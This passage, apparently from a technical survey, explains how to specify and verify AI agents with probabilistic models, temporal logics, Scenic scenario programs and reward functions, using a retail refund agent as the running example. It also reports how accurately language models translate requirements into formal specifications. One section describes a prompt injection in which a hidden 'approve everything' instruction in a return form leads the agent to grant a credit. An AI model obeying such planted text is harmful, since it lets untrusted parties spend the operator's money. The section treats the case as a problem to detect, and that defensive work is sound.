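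A modeller must also decide what people know when they choose. Suppose a customer returns two boxes with a brick in one of them, and the warehouse opens one box at random. If the customer packs before the draw, the brick goes undetected with probability one half. If the model places the customer's choice after the draw, the customer can put the brick in the box that stays closed, so in the worst case it always goes undetected. The two models may differ only in the order of two lines of code.

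*noDice* (2026) presents a programming language with both random and unweighted choices. It explains that combining the two naively can make the meaning of three consecutive steps depend on how they are grouped. The language avoids this by assigning each program a convex set of distributions, but the standard version of that approach still does not let programmers freely reorder unrelated lines. Liell-Cock and Staton (2026), in *Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely*, restore this freedom by naming each source of uncertainty. In their language, a coin of unknown bias is a coin whose weight the programmer leaves open, and existing software for exact inference still works on programs that use such coins.

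### When the agent cannot see the state

A partially observable MDP (POMDP) adds observations to the model, along with the probability of each observation in each state. The agent must act on what it has observed so far. Suppose 2% of returned parcels contain the wrong item, and the inspection passes 10% of those and 99% of the others. After a recorded pass, the chance that the parcel contains the wrong item is about 0.21%, which an agent ignores if it treats *verified* as a plain fact. If the retailer knows only that the inspection passes between 5% and 20% of wrong items, that chance is between about 0.10% and 0.41%.

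*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) builds such ranges for learned perception systems. The method uses labelled data to count how often the system reports each observation in each true state, then puts a confidence interval around each frequency. The retailer could do the same by reopening a sample of inspected parcels.

Partial observation makes planning much harder. Suilen and colleagues note that finding the best policy for a POMDP over unlimited time is undecidable, so no algorithm can solve every case. Checking a given agent with finite memory is easier, because the agent and the environment together form an ordinary Markov chain, though possibly a huge one.

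### Environments written as programs

No one could list every state of a busy street, because positions, speeds and headings vary continuously. A probabilistic program instead describes such an environment by defining a probability distribution over its states. Some values in the code are random, so each run produces one sample from that distribution. *Scenic* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) presents a language of this kind for scenes in driving and robotics. The example below adapts one from CARLA's *Scenic*, a guide for users of the CARLA driving simulator, and omits the lines that load the map.

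```
behavior BrakeLate():
    gap = Range(8, 12)
    try:
        do FollowLaneBehavior(10)
    interrupt when withinDistanceToAnyObjs(self, gap):
        take SetBrakeAction(1.0)

lane = Uniform(*network.lanes)
obstacle = new Trash on lane.centerline
lead = new Car following roadDirection from obstacle for Range(-50, -30),
    with behavior BrakeLate()
ego = new Car following roadDirection from lead for Range(-15, -10)
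require (distance to intersection) > 80
```

The program puts a trash can in a random lane. A lead car starts 30 to 50 metres before it, drives at 10 metres per second, and brakes fully once something is within 8 to 12 metres. The car under test, `ego`, starts 10 to 15 metres behind the lead car. Scenic draws a value from each range and discards scenes within 80 metres of an intersection. According to its tutorial, it also rejects physically impossible scenes, such as those with two overlapping cars. It passes the rest to the simulator. Other Scenic commands can require a condition to hold throughout a simulation or at some point in it.

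`Range(-50, -30)` is a uniform distribution, so it treats every distance between 30 and 50 metres as equally likely. An engineer who writes it without knowing the real distribution claims much more than they know, and a failure rate from such samples does not estimate the failure rate on real roads. Scenic also lets the engineer leave a value without a fixed distribution, and a companion tool, VerifAI, then searches the allowed range for values that make the system fail. This resembles nondeterminism, except that a search that finds no failure does not prove that none exists.

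People use Scenic mostly for testing and training. Fremont and colleagues report industrial case studies on a Boeing aircraft navigation system and the Apollo self-driving platform. *3D Environment Modeling for Falsification and Beyond with Scenic 3.0* (2023) added three-dimensional shapes and richer requirements about time to the language.

In *ScenicRules*, Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) combine 200 common driving scenarios and 27 near-accidents with 19 formal driving rules. They chose half the common scenarios from 3,232 possible combinations of manoeuvres and positions, so that every combination left out differs from the nearest chosen one in at most two of seven features. The near-accidents come from Californian collision reports. The language model Gemini 2.5 Flash turned a summary of each report into a Scenic program in about 30 seconds, and most programs needed only minor corrections.

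The team then searched for violations by two simulated driving agents. In common scenarios without pedestrians or cyclists, a rule-based planner broke at least one rule in 76.6% of samples, and an agent trained by reinforcement learning did so in 96.9%. These figures are less serious than they sound because the rules include staying near the centre of the lane as well as avoiding collisions, and the search concentrates on situations in which the agents do badly.

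Language models are less reliable when working from regulations. *Chat2Scenic* (Gao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that writes Scenic programs piece by piece from 123 scenario descriptions, many of them based on vehicle regulations. Its code compiled for 76% of the descriptions, compared with 30% and 16% for two earlier methods. But a program that compiles can still misrepresent the scenario, for example by putting a pedestrian on the wrong side of the road, and the system's overall accuracy score was only 58%.

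Programs can also come from demonstrations. In *Interactive Program Synthesis for Modeling Collaborative Physical Activities from Narrated Demonstrations* (2025), participants acted out a task twice while explaining it, and software turned the differences between the two performances into random ranges in a Scenic program. Two performances are enough to show that something varies, but they provide little evidence of how likely each variation is.

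### Learning the numbers from data

The retailer could estimate its Markov chain from logs. Suppose the logs contain 4,000 steps that begin in *request*, of which 3,800 lead to *verified*, 40 to *paid wrongly* and 160 back to *request*. These frequencies match the single numbers in the table, but another 4,000 steps would have produced slightly different ones, and small errors can accumulate over a long run. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (2026) reviews the usual remedy, which is to compute a confidence interval for each transition probability and build an interval model from these intervals.

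All the intervals have to be right at the same time. If the retailer wants 95% confidence overall, it can divide the 5% allowance for error among the five transitions in the table and compute each interval at 99% confidence. The chance that at least one interval is wrong is then at most 5%, because it cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) divides the allowance this way, counting only transitions whose outcome is uncertain. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* divides it among all combinations of state, action and next state. This chain has 16 such combinations, so the intervals would be wider.

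The choice of formula makes a large difference for rare events. Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound that does not depend on how rare the event is, puts the chance of wrongful payment between 0% and 3.6%. The Clopper–Pearson method, which uses the exact binomial distribution, gives about 0.64% to 1.48% from the same 40 cases. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that the Clopper–Pearson interval always lies inside Hoeffding's. With either formula, halving the width requires roughly four times as much data.

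The zero in Hoeffding's interval also lets nature remove a transition completely. This changes which states the system can reach and complicates the calculations. If the retailer knows that wrongful payments happen, it can replace the zero with a tiny positive number.

With at least 95% confidence, the true chain is then one of those the interval model allows, so anything proved for all of them also holds for it. This assumes that the logged steps are independent and that conditions stay the same. A confidence interval accounts for sampling error, but not for changes such as a new fraud technique or a change of warehouse. The intervals in the table are somewhat wider than the data require, which allows for some change, but no statistical theorem determines how much extra width is enough.

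Intervals can also come from abstraction. If an engineer divides a robot's floor into squares, the model no longer distinguishes between positions within a square. The chance of hitting a wall depends on the exact position, so the model gives each square a range of probabilities. Smaller squares will narrow this range, but more data will not. Suilen and colleagues therefore warn against assuming that the uncertainty in a robust model is always epistemic.

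For richer environments, the model's structure has to be learned as well as its parameters. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that many machine-learning methods are confidently wrong in unfamiliar situations. In theory, Bayesian inference solves this by keeping a probability distribution over models that fit the data, but the exact calculation is usually intractable. They see promise in neural networks that approximate this calculation and in language models that write probabilistic programs, which people can at least read.

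### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models, like specifications, by how much safety each would provide. The examples are again illustrations.

| Level | World model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions about the world remain implicit in the training data and the system's design | A refund agent trained on past conversations |
| 1 | A trained simulator whose workings are opaque | A neural network that plays the customers |
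| 2 | A learned system that generates causal models with probabilities, which people test by checking that it gives enough credence to models written by humans | A generator of fraud models that must find the analysts' own model plausible |
| 3 | One or more causal models with probabilities, perhaps drafted by AI, that human experts have fully audited | The refund chain with its intervals, after fraud analysts and warehouse managers have checked every state and number |
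| 4 | Models formally verified as sound abstractions of the basic laws of physics | A robot arm's motion, derived from mechanics with proven error bounds |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | "No payment call without a recorded pass", enforced by a program |

One system can use models at several levels, such as a strong model of its sensors and a weaker one of the people around it. The paper places programs written by language models at level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people check them. It places models that engineers write by hand at level 4 or 5. That seems too high by the paper's own definitions, since nobody has derived the habits of warehouse staff from physics. Even a perfect physical theory would leave gaps. For example, the authors acknowledge that whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that the laws of physics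 alone do not supply.

The paper also considers the objection that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. It replies that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that any other approach to safety also relies on assumptions about the world, which a model merely makes explicit. This is right, but the resulting guarantee could still be useless. If the interval that reflected the model's uncertainty about wrongful payments ran from 0% to 40%, the model would be correct, but the retailer would learn almost nothing from it. The paper also argues that if an AI system can carry out complicated and dangerous plans reliably, the world must be predictable enough to model. That may be so, but no one may be able to audit the model that makes those predictions.

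## Choosing a logic for the requirement

Besides an environment model, which describes what can happen, the retailer needs a language for stating what should happen. The right language depends on the requirement. Some requirements concern the order of events, others a probability or a measured quantity, and a few can only be judged by comparing several runs. Requirements written in more expressive logics usually take more computation to check, so it makes sense to pick the least expressive logic that can state the requirement.

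### Linear temporal logic, for the order of events

A formula of linear temporal logic (LTL), which Pnueli proposed in 1977, is true or false at each position of a single trace. A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at the trace's first position. Formulas combine atoms using "not" (`!`), "and" (`&`), "if … then" (`=>`) and temporal operators.

| Operator | True at a position if |
|---|---|
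| `X a` (next) | *a* holds at the next position |
| `F a` (eventually) | *a* holds now or later |
| `G a` (always) | *a* holds now and at every later position |
| `a U b` (until) | *b* holds now or later, and *a* holds at every position before that |
| `a W b` (weak until) | `a U b` is true, or *a* holds for the rest of the trace |
| `Y a` (previous) | *a* held one position ago |
| `O a` (once) | *a* holds now or held earlier |
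| `a S b` (since) | *b* holds now or held earlier, and *a* has held at every position after that |

The refund rule for one item could be written as `!pay W verified`, which means no payment until the item is verified, and no payment at all if it never is. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) uses the same pattern to stop a travel agent from booking a trip before checking the distance. The refund formula differs slightly from the original rule because it allows payment in the same step as verification. `G ( pay => Y O verified )` requires verification in an earlier step. The two formulas differ only if the trace can record both events in one step.

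"Since" can prevent the double payment that the original rule allowed:

`G ( pay => Y ( !pay S verified ) )`

The formula requires that whenever the agent pays, the item was verified earlier and the agent has not paid for it since. This works if *verified* is an event that occurs only at the moment the item passes inspection. If *verified* is a state that stays true afterwards, it is still true just before a second payment, so the formula allows that payment too.

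Past-time operators suit tool-using agents because they refer only to events that have already happened when the agent proposes a call. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) builds an agent's rules from "previous", "once" and "since", and can restrict each operator to events that concern the same order or fall within a time window. The paper also proves that its checker accepts a history exactly when the history satisfies the rule as interpreted in temporal logic.

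LTL originally described systems that never stop. Its finite-trace version, LTL<sub>f</sub>, has the same syntax, but some formulas change meaning. On an infinite trace, `G F report` requires the agent to report to its supervisor infinitely often. De Giacomo and Vardi point out in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* that on a finite trace, it only requires the last step to be a report. `G ( request => F reply )` is still useful on a finite trace, where it requires that a reply follow every request before the run ends.

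LTL<sub>f</sub> cannot express some simple patterns that regular expressions can, such as "every second event is a log entry, whatever the others are". De Giacomo and Vardi define a logic that adds regular expressions to LTL<sub>f</sub> without raising the worst-case complexity class. Atoms are only true or false, so LTL alone cannot compare a refund with the price in an order. Anand and colleagues leave such conditions to a separate arithmetic and text solver. They also give each route its own atoms, so that checking the distance from Toronto to Chicago does not permit a booking to Montreal. *Sapien* (2026) instead uses regular expressions that carry data values from one tool call to the next.

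LTL also cannot express what remains possible, because it describes only what happens in a run. Computation tree logic (CTL) can, because it treats the future as branching. `A` means "on every continuation" and `E` means "on some continuation", so `AG EF human` means "whatever happens, the customer can still reach a human". *CaMeLoT* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to change a password only if it finds a suspicious transaction. The specification requires that the change remain possible after the agent has checked the transactions. Requiring the agent to eventually change the password would be wrong, because there may be no suspicious transaction.

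Deciding whether any trace can satisfy an LTL<sub>f</sub> formula is PSPACE-complete. The memory needed grows only polynomially with the formula's length, but every known algorithm can take exponential time. According to *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (2026), limiting the length of traces makes the problem NP-complete, which is still hard in the worst case.

Many tools first translate the formula into an automaton, a machine that reads the trace one step at a time. *Solving MDPs with LTLf+ and PPLTL+ Temporal Objectives* (2025) notes that the automaton's size can be doubly exponential in the size of a formula about the future, but only singly exponential for one about the past. For a formula of size 5, that means roughly 2<sup>32</sup> (about four billion) states compared with 2<sup>5</sup> (32). Such worst cases are uncommon, and *DeepDFA* (2026) describes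 the automata as often quite small in practice. The automaton for `!pay W verified` has three states: not yet verified, verified, and violated.

### PCTL, for probabilities

Hansson and Jonsson's logic from 1994 is probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL). It replaces CTL's "every" and "some" with an operator `P` and a bound on a probability. Inside the brackets after `P` comes a statement about a run, built with "next", "until" or their abbreviations, which may have a limit on the number of steps. The refund requirement becomes:

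`P<=0.01 [ F paid_wrongly ]`

The requirement "the probability of ever paying wrongly is at most 0.01" holds if the runs that begin in the starting state and reach *paid wrongly* have a total probability of at most 0.01. If the model contains probability intervals or free choices, this must be true even in the worst case.

The word "ever" makes the requirement stricter than a 1% limit on each round. In the refund chain whose probabilities are single numbers, some customers face the 1% risk several times, so the chain narrowly violates the requirement. An agent that never pays would satisfy the requirement, so the retailer might add `P>=0.95 [ F<=10 paid_correctly ]`, which requires at least a 95% chance of paying correctly within ten steps.

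In PCTL, every temporal operator must have its own `P`. FRET's formula for runway incursions follows this rule. The formula `P>=0.99 [ G ( request => F reply ) ]` means "with probability at least 0.99, every request in the run gets a reply". It breaks the rule because the `F` has no `P` directly around it. A larger logic, PCTL*, allows such formulas, but checking them takes more computation. PRISM has operators for expected costs and long-run averages, which PCTL cannot express.

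A single trace cannot violate the refund requirement, since one wrongful payment is compatible with a probability of 1%. To judge it, the retailer needs either a model or statistics from many runs. For a Markov chain, checking time grows polynomially with the number of states and linearly with the length of the formula. The usual obstacle is the number of states, which multiplies with each component added to the model.

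### Signal temporal logic, for continuous quantities

Suppose a warehouse robot must stay at least 2 metres away from people. Signal temporal logic (STL) has atoms that compare a measured quantity with a constant, and temporal operators labelled with time intervals. For example, `G[0,2] ( distance >= 2 )` means "for the next two seconds, the distance is at least 2 metres".

Signal Temporal Logic (STL) can be used to check whether a trace satisfies a formula and to compute a robustness score, which measures how far the trace is from the border between satisfying and violating the formula. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2020) defines the score of an atom as the measured value minus the limit.

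| Time | Distance | Distance minus limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 3.1 m | 1.1 |
| 1 s | 2.6 m | 0.6 |
| 2 s | 2.3 m | 0.3 |

"Always" takes the lowest score in the interval, so the robustness is 0.3. "Eventually" takes the highest, so `F[0,2] ( distance >= 3 )`, with atom scores of 0.1, −0.4 and −0.7, has a robustness of 0.1. In the remaining rules, which *A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control* (2020) sets out, "and" takes the lower of two scores, "or" takes the higher, and "not" reverses the sign.

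*Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) states in a theorem that a positive robustness score guarantees that the trace satisfies the formula, and a negative score guarantees that the trace violates it. A score of exactly zero guarantees neither. With a score of 0.3, the verdict holds if every distance reading is wrong by less than 0.3 metres. If the sensor can be wrong by half a metre, the robot may have come too close.

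The score has several weaknesses. It reflects only the worst moment, so a robot that stays 2.3 metres from somebody throughout also scores 0.3. Researchers have proposed averaged and smoothed versions. The score also depends on the units when a formula combines different quantities. If the margins are 0.3 metres for distance and 0.2 metres per second for speed, the combined score is 0.2, the speed margin. If the engineer records distance in kilometres, the distance margin becomes 0.0003 and sets the score instead. The sign does not change, but a program that tries to raise the score will now try to increase the distance margin rather than the speed margin. The score can also miss a violation if a person steps too close between two readings.

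STL describes one run at a time, so like LTL it cannot express probabilities or what remains possible. Computing the score of a recorded trace takes little computation, and *On the Robustness of Temporal Properties for Stochastic Models* (2013) mentions an efficient algorithm for this in the Breach tool. *RTAMT* (2020) presents monitors that compute scores while a system runs. It distinguishes formulas that refer only to the past from those whose future operators have a time limit, since a monitor may have to wait five seconds to evaluate "within five seconds". Proving that every possible run of a continuous system satisfies a formula is much harder, and no algorithm can do it for all systems.

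### Requirements that compare several runs

Suppose the refund agent may grant a goodwill credit of up to £20 at its discretion. One customer leaves the "delivery notes" field of the return form empty, and the agent refuses the credit. Another customer's case is identical except that this field contains a hidden instruction to approve everything, and the agent grants the credit. Either decision is acceptable by itself, and only comparing the two shows that the agent followed text that should have had no authority.

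Computer scientists call a requirement on sets of traces a hyperproperty. HyperLTL, an extension of LTL, expresses many of them by naming the traces and stating which trace each atom refers to:

`forall t1, t2: G same_trusted_inputs[t1,t2] => G ( credit[t1] <=> credit[t2] )`

The requirement is that the agent grants the credit at the same steps in any two runs with the same trusted inputs throughout. The same pattern covers secrets by requiring visible outputs to stay the same when only the secret changes. The retailer must decide which inputs to trust, since a customer's description of a broken lamp ought to affect whether the agent grants the credit.

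HyperLTL cannot express probabilities, which is awkward for language models because they usually generate text partly at random. Two runs with identical inputs may differ by chance and violate the formula. Engineers can use the same random numbers in both runs, or use a probabilistic extension of HyperLTL that compares how likely each output is.

To check a formula about all pairs of traces, a tool can run two copies of the model side by side, which turns a model with 1,000 states into one with up to a million. Formulas that mix "for every trace" with "there is a trace" can take far more computation, since each switch between the two may add another exponential to the complexity. A runtime monitor normally has only one run to check, so it has no second trace to compare. It could rerun the agent without the suspicious text, or enforce a stricter rule about a single trace. For example, the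 calendar agent's privacy labels restrict where private text may go, whether or not that text would have changed anything.

#### Harm compared with doing nothing

A customer may lose money even if the agent behaves perfectly. A fairer requirement limits the loss that the agent causes, which means comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a specification against causing harm needs formal definitions of both harm and causation, and that neither is easy to give in general. One simple version limits the increase in probability:

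`P( loss | do(act) ) - P( loss | do(nothing) ) <= 0.001`

The `do` notation, from Judea Pearl's work on causality, means that the modeller forces the action in the model. This matters because the agent may act mostly on accounts that were already in trouble, and anyone comparing raw loss rates would then blame the agent for those losses.

Even this difference can hide harm. If 2% of customers would lose money when the agent acts and 2% would when it does nothing, the difference is zero. The same customers may lose in both cases, or the agent may prevent losses for one 2% of customers and cause them for another. The share it harms can be anywhere between 0% and 2%, and more data on the two rates alone will not narrow that range. To narrow it, the retailer needs a causal model that links the two outcomes for each customer.

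The baseline is also difficult to choose. For the dressing robot, doing nothing while somebody leans on it for balance may be the most harmful option. No standard logic or checker exists for such requirements on AI agents, and the computation needed to check them depends on the causal model.

#### Acting only on good grounds

Epistemic logic adds an operator `K` for "the agent knows". `K genuine` is true if the return is genuine in every possible run that the agent cannot yet distinguish from the current one. Its truth depends on other runs as well, so the trace alone is not enough to check it. `G ( pay => K genuine )` means "the agent pays only when it knows that the return is genuine".

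That formula is too strict for the retailer because it would forbid every refund. Even after a recorded pass, a run with a brick in the box can look the same to the agent as one with a lamp. The retailer could instead require a probability of at least 99% that the item is correct, given what the agent has observed. With the earlier figures, the chance of a wrong item after a recorded pass is at most 0.41%, so the agent may pay.

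Verification tools exist for agents whose beliefs are explicit. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) describes a model checker for programs that store their beliefs, goals and plans as logical statements. The checker can prove, for instance, that a robot will eventually believe it has reached its destination, but this does not prove that the belief is true.

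A language model has no such list of beliefs. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a rule against a chatbot giving advice it "believes" to be harmful requires a reliable way to extract its beliefs, which is difficult for an opaque model. Barke and Murali instead suggest checking the evidence in a single trace. Any belief that an agent acts on must follow from its observable history, and the agent must drop the belief if later evidence contradicts it. For example, if a shopper asks for a keyboard with "clicky" switches, a trusted tool response must have confirmed the switch type before the agent orders one.

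They also propose that two agents commit to a shared plan only if each knows the plan and knows that the other knows it. Checking such nested knowledge takes a lot of computation. If the agents remember everything they have observed, no tower of exponentials of fixed height bounds the worst-case running time.

### Specifications and reward functions

Developers often train agents by reinforcement learning, in which a reward function gives a number for each step. The agent learns to maximise the expected total, usually with future rewards discounted by a constant factor per step. A standard reward is also Markovian, meaning it depends only on the current step. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that such reward functions typically cannot express counterfactual queries, hyperproperties or properties in probabilistic temporal logics.

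Whether a reward function can express a task depends on what counts as expressing it. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, show that if the task is a single policy that always takes the same action in a given state, some reward function makes that policy optimal. They consider this test too weak, because training rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment, so they require the reward to rank all policies correctly, including the mediocre ones. They prove three limits on what rewards can express by that standard.

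- **Thresholds.** Suppose the retailer wants to keep an expected count of wrongful payments under a limit and, subject to that, refund customers as fast as possible. A single reward can combine the two goals only as a weighted sum, so enough extra speed will always compensate for more wrongful payments. Except in trivial cases, no weights give the right ranking.
- **Aversion to risk.** Somebody may prefer a certain 5 points to a 50% chance of 11, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. The usual remedy is to apply a curve to the total that makes additional points count for less. Skalse and Abate prove that for discount factors of at least 0.5, no Markovian reward can reproduce such a curve over all possible trajectories.
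- **Possibility.** "Always be able to return to the start" depends on what the environment allows. For any one known environment, an engineer can list the states from which return is impossible and penalise them. No single reward function works in every environment.

A single Markov reward function can fail to express even a set of acceptable policies. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) studies tasks of this kind, and *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) discusses a case with two states in which the agent must choose a different action in each. If going left in the first state and right in the second is optimal, and so is the reverse, then both actions must be optimal in both states. Going left in both states is then optimal too, although the task forbids it. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that several reward functions used together can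 always characterise a given set of deterministic policies.

Some of the gap comes from missing memory. A reward that depends only on the current step cannot penalise an unverified payment unless the state records whether verification has happened, but that record is easy to add. Other differences remain even with memory. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) compares 17 ways to state objectives and finds that LTL can distinguish some policies more sharply than discounted rewards can. For example, an agent that runs for ever with a tiny probability of paying wrongly at each step will almost certainly violate "never pay wrongly" at some point, while an agent whose probability is exactly zero never will. A discounted reward gives the two almost the same value.

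They also proved that no way of scoring individual trajectories can express "at least this probability, and more is no better". The average score rises steadily with the probability of the desired trajectory, so the agent always gains by raising that probability. A PCTL bound can express this requirement, because the agent gains nothing more once it meets the bound. Dalrymple and colleagues regard this cut-off as an advantage, since an agent that can fully satisfy its specification has no reason to keep optimising. The drawback is that, under the refund requirement, a 0.9% risk of wrongful payment counts as no worse than a 0.1% risk.

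Rewards are better at expressing degrees. If one agent pays valid refunds in a day, another in three days and a third in nine, all three satisfy "eventually pays", and only a reward ranks them. Subramani and colleagues prove that when nothing is random, an LTL formula cannot put three policies in strict order, because each either satisfies it or does not. When nobody can write down a rule, people can also train a reward model by judging examples, as researchers did to teach a simulated robot to backflip. However, Dalrymple and colleagues warn that such data usually fit many reward functions and that people cannot easily inspect the learned one.

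Rewards are also easier to learn from. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (2021) proves that an algorithm can guarantee efficient learning in every environment only for LTL formulas whose truth is settled within a fixed number of steps. "Eventually reach the dock" does not qualify, because the outcome can depend on an event so rare that no fixed number of attempts is sure to reveal it. "Reach the dock within 100 steps" avoids the problem. Discounting has a similar effect on rewards because it makes the distant future nearly irrelevant.

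Subramani and colleagues doubt that any formalism is both the most expressive and easy to optimise. For the refund agent, it is sensible to write the limits as specifications and use a reward for preferences, such as faster replies, among the policies that respect them. Skalse and Abate point to existing learning algorithms that accept constraints of this kind. The robustness score falls between a specification and a reward, since it comes from a specification but gives a planner or a learning algorithm a number to improve. *Model Predictive Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specification* (2017) applies STL to control in this way.

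### Matching requirements to logics

Barke and Murali match about twenty agent requirements to logics. They found rules about ordering, permissions, budgets and probabilities in existing work on agent reliability. They extended that work to include independence from untrusted text, and they describe their requirements about contradicted beliefs and shared plans as speculative. The table draws partly on their list, but the assessments of the tools are not theirs.

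| Requirement | Suitable logic | Maturity of the tools |
|---|---|---|
| No payment before the item is verified | LTL<sub>f</sub> or past-time LTL | High for ordinary software; working prototypes for language-model agents |
| Every "acquire" has a "release" before the next "acquire" | Regular expressions over events | High for ordinary software; prototypes such as *Sapien* for agents |
| The customer can always still reach a human | CTL | High for finite models; early for agents |
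| Total spending stays within the budget | Temporal logic with arithmetic | High for the arithmetic solvers; prototypes for agents |
| The probability of ever paying wrongly is at most 0.01 | PCTL | High, if somebody can justify the model |
| The robot stays at least 2 metres from people | STL | High for monitoring; limited for proofs about continuous systems |
| Private text never reaches an outsider | Information-flow labels or types | Good for ordinary programs; coarse once text passes through a language model |
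| A credit does not depend on untrusted text | HyperLTL, or a probabilistic version | Research tools for small models |
| The agent raises a customer's risk of loss by at most 0.1 percentage points | Causal model with `do` or counterfactual queries | No standard tools for agents |
| The agent pays only with good grounds to believe the return is genuine | Epistemic logic, or a trace rule about recorded evidence | Research tools for explicit beliefs; none that reliably read a language model's beliefs |
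| Two agents act on a plan only if each knows that the other knows it | Epistemic logic for several agents | Research tools for small models |

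## Drafting a specification and checking that it says what was meant

Suppose the retailer wants its agent to "confirm before paying" and asks a language model to write this as a formula with the atoms *confirm* and *pay*. The result can be wrong in three ways, and each needs a different check.

The model might return `G ( pay => Y O )`, which any parser will reject because `O` ("once") has nothing to apply to. It might instead return `G ( confirm => F pay )`, which is well formed but has the wrong meaning. This formula requires every confirmation to lead to a payment, and it allows payments that nobody confirmed. A parser will accept it, so somebody has to compare it with the requirement.

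The model might also return `G ( pay => Y O confirm )`, which requires a confirmation before any payment, as the retailer asked. But if the retailer wanted the rule to stop thieves who have taken over a customer's account, it will fail, because a thief can confirm a refund. Comparing the formula with the retailer's sentence will not reveal this mistake, since the translation is correct. The retailer has to check the rule against the hazards it was meant to prevent.

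### How well language models write specifications

Language models now rarely produce malformed formulas. How often they get the meaning wrong depends on the model and the task.

The most quoted figures come from *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024), which tested models on the planning domain definition language (PDDL). PDDL describes a problem for an automated planner in two files, one defining the possible actions and the other listing the objects, the starting state and the goal. Models received the first file and an English description, and had to write the second. The tasks involved stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms and painting floor tiles. With no examples in its prompt, GPT-4o wrote files that a parser accepted in 96.1% of cases and that a planner could solve in 94.4%, but only 24.8% described the right problem. The highest score for describing the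 right problem was 34.2%, from Gemma 2 27B, a smaller open-weight model further trained on the task.

A planner solves whatever problem it receives, so a file can be solvable and still be wrong. If the task is to turn two towers of blocks upside down and the file mentions only one, the planner will find a plan for one tower. Zuo and colleagues therefore compare each file with a reference. Their program turns both files into graphs, adds any facts that the goal implies, and checks whether the graphs match, ignoring object names. They proved that this test accepts a file exactly when it describes the same problem as the reference. Many of the errors it found had little to do with understanding English. The models repeatedly declared object types, as better-known versions of these tasks do, although the file they were given had no types.

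Dantas and colleagues cite the range from 24.8% to 34.2% as evidence that specification is the bottleneck for safe agents. That range is for 2024 models, and newer models do far better on the same benchmark. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Rosa, Santos and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 60 problems from the benchmark, again without giving them examples. Claude Opus 4.7's first drafts were correct for 58 of the 60 problems, GPT-5.5's for 55 of the 59 it completed, and the much weaker GPT-4.1-mini's for 11 of 60. After up to two rounds of repair, Opus 4.7 had all 60 right.

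The accuracy of the files is less certain for harder problems. When the tasks involved durations or numerical quantities, the final files from the two stronger models matched the reference exactly in only 7% to 25% of cases, though a file can differ from the reference and still describe the task faithfully. The system's own checks, which included a language model acting as critic, accepted between 93% and 100% of the same files. The true accuracy lies between these figures, and the critic does little to narrow the range. When the researchers inspected 24 outputs by hand, the critic agreed with them on 13. It had rejected 8 of the 17 faithful files and accepted 3 of the 7 unfaithful ones. Repair can also make a draft worse. In one group of tasks, GPT-4.1-mini's exact matches fell from 67% to 57% after repair.

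#### Temporal logic

In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) had six models each translate 15 requirements from real software documents into temporal logic five times. They judged all 450 formulas by hand. GPT-5.2 was right on the first try 83% of the time, Gemini 3 Pro 81% and Claude Opus 4.5 75%. About a quarter of all the formulas were wrong, but the researchers recorded only two syntax errors. Thirty-two formulas left out part of the requirement, and 23 could be true while the system violated it.

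The hardest requirement allowed operators to override an automatic mode manually, except under two special conditions. The models got it right only 17% of the time. In simplified form, a typical wrong answer was:

`G ( automatic & !special => X override_allowed )`

This implication requires the override to be available in ordinary conditions, but it does not forbid the override in special ones. When *special* is true, the "if" part is false, so the implication is true whether or not the override is available. Another requirement stated that only the person who started a call may talk and everyone else may only listen. Many formulas covered the speaker or the listeners but not both, and only 27% were correct.

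Several of the models, including GPT-5.2, produced at least one correct formula in five tries for 93% of the requirements. That helps only if somebody can tell which formula is correct. Agreement between tries is a poor guide, because GPT-5.2 was the most accurate model on the first try but also the least consistent. Some of its formulas looked different but meant the same thing.

The models in this study could invent their own atoms, but the retailer's formulas must use the events recorded in its tool log. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) tested this harder task on older models. Given five examples, 78.2% of GPT-4o's formulas were syntactically correct, but only 14.7% had the right meaning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got the meaning right in 15.4% of cases, and a system built for the task did so in 27.8%. Current models would probably score higher, as they do on planning problems, but the 83% may not carry over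 to a vocabulary fixed by someone else.

Translations are also harder to grade when the translator can choose its own atoms. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) covers translation into a logic that describes what groups of agents can bring about. A correct answer may name its atoms and agents differently from the reference, so a program has no common model in which to compare the two formulas. The researchers instead used language models as judges and checked six of them against human experts. Any accuracy reported this way depends partly on how good the judge is.

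#### Requirements that have no translation

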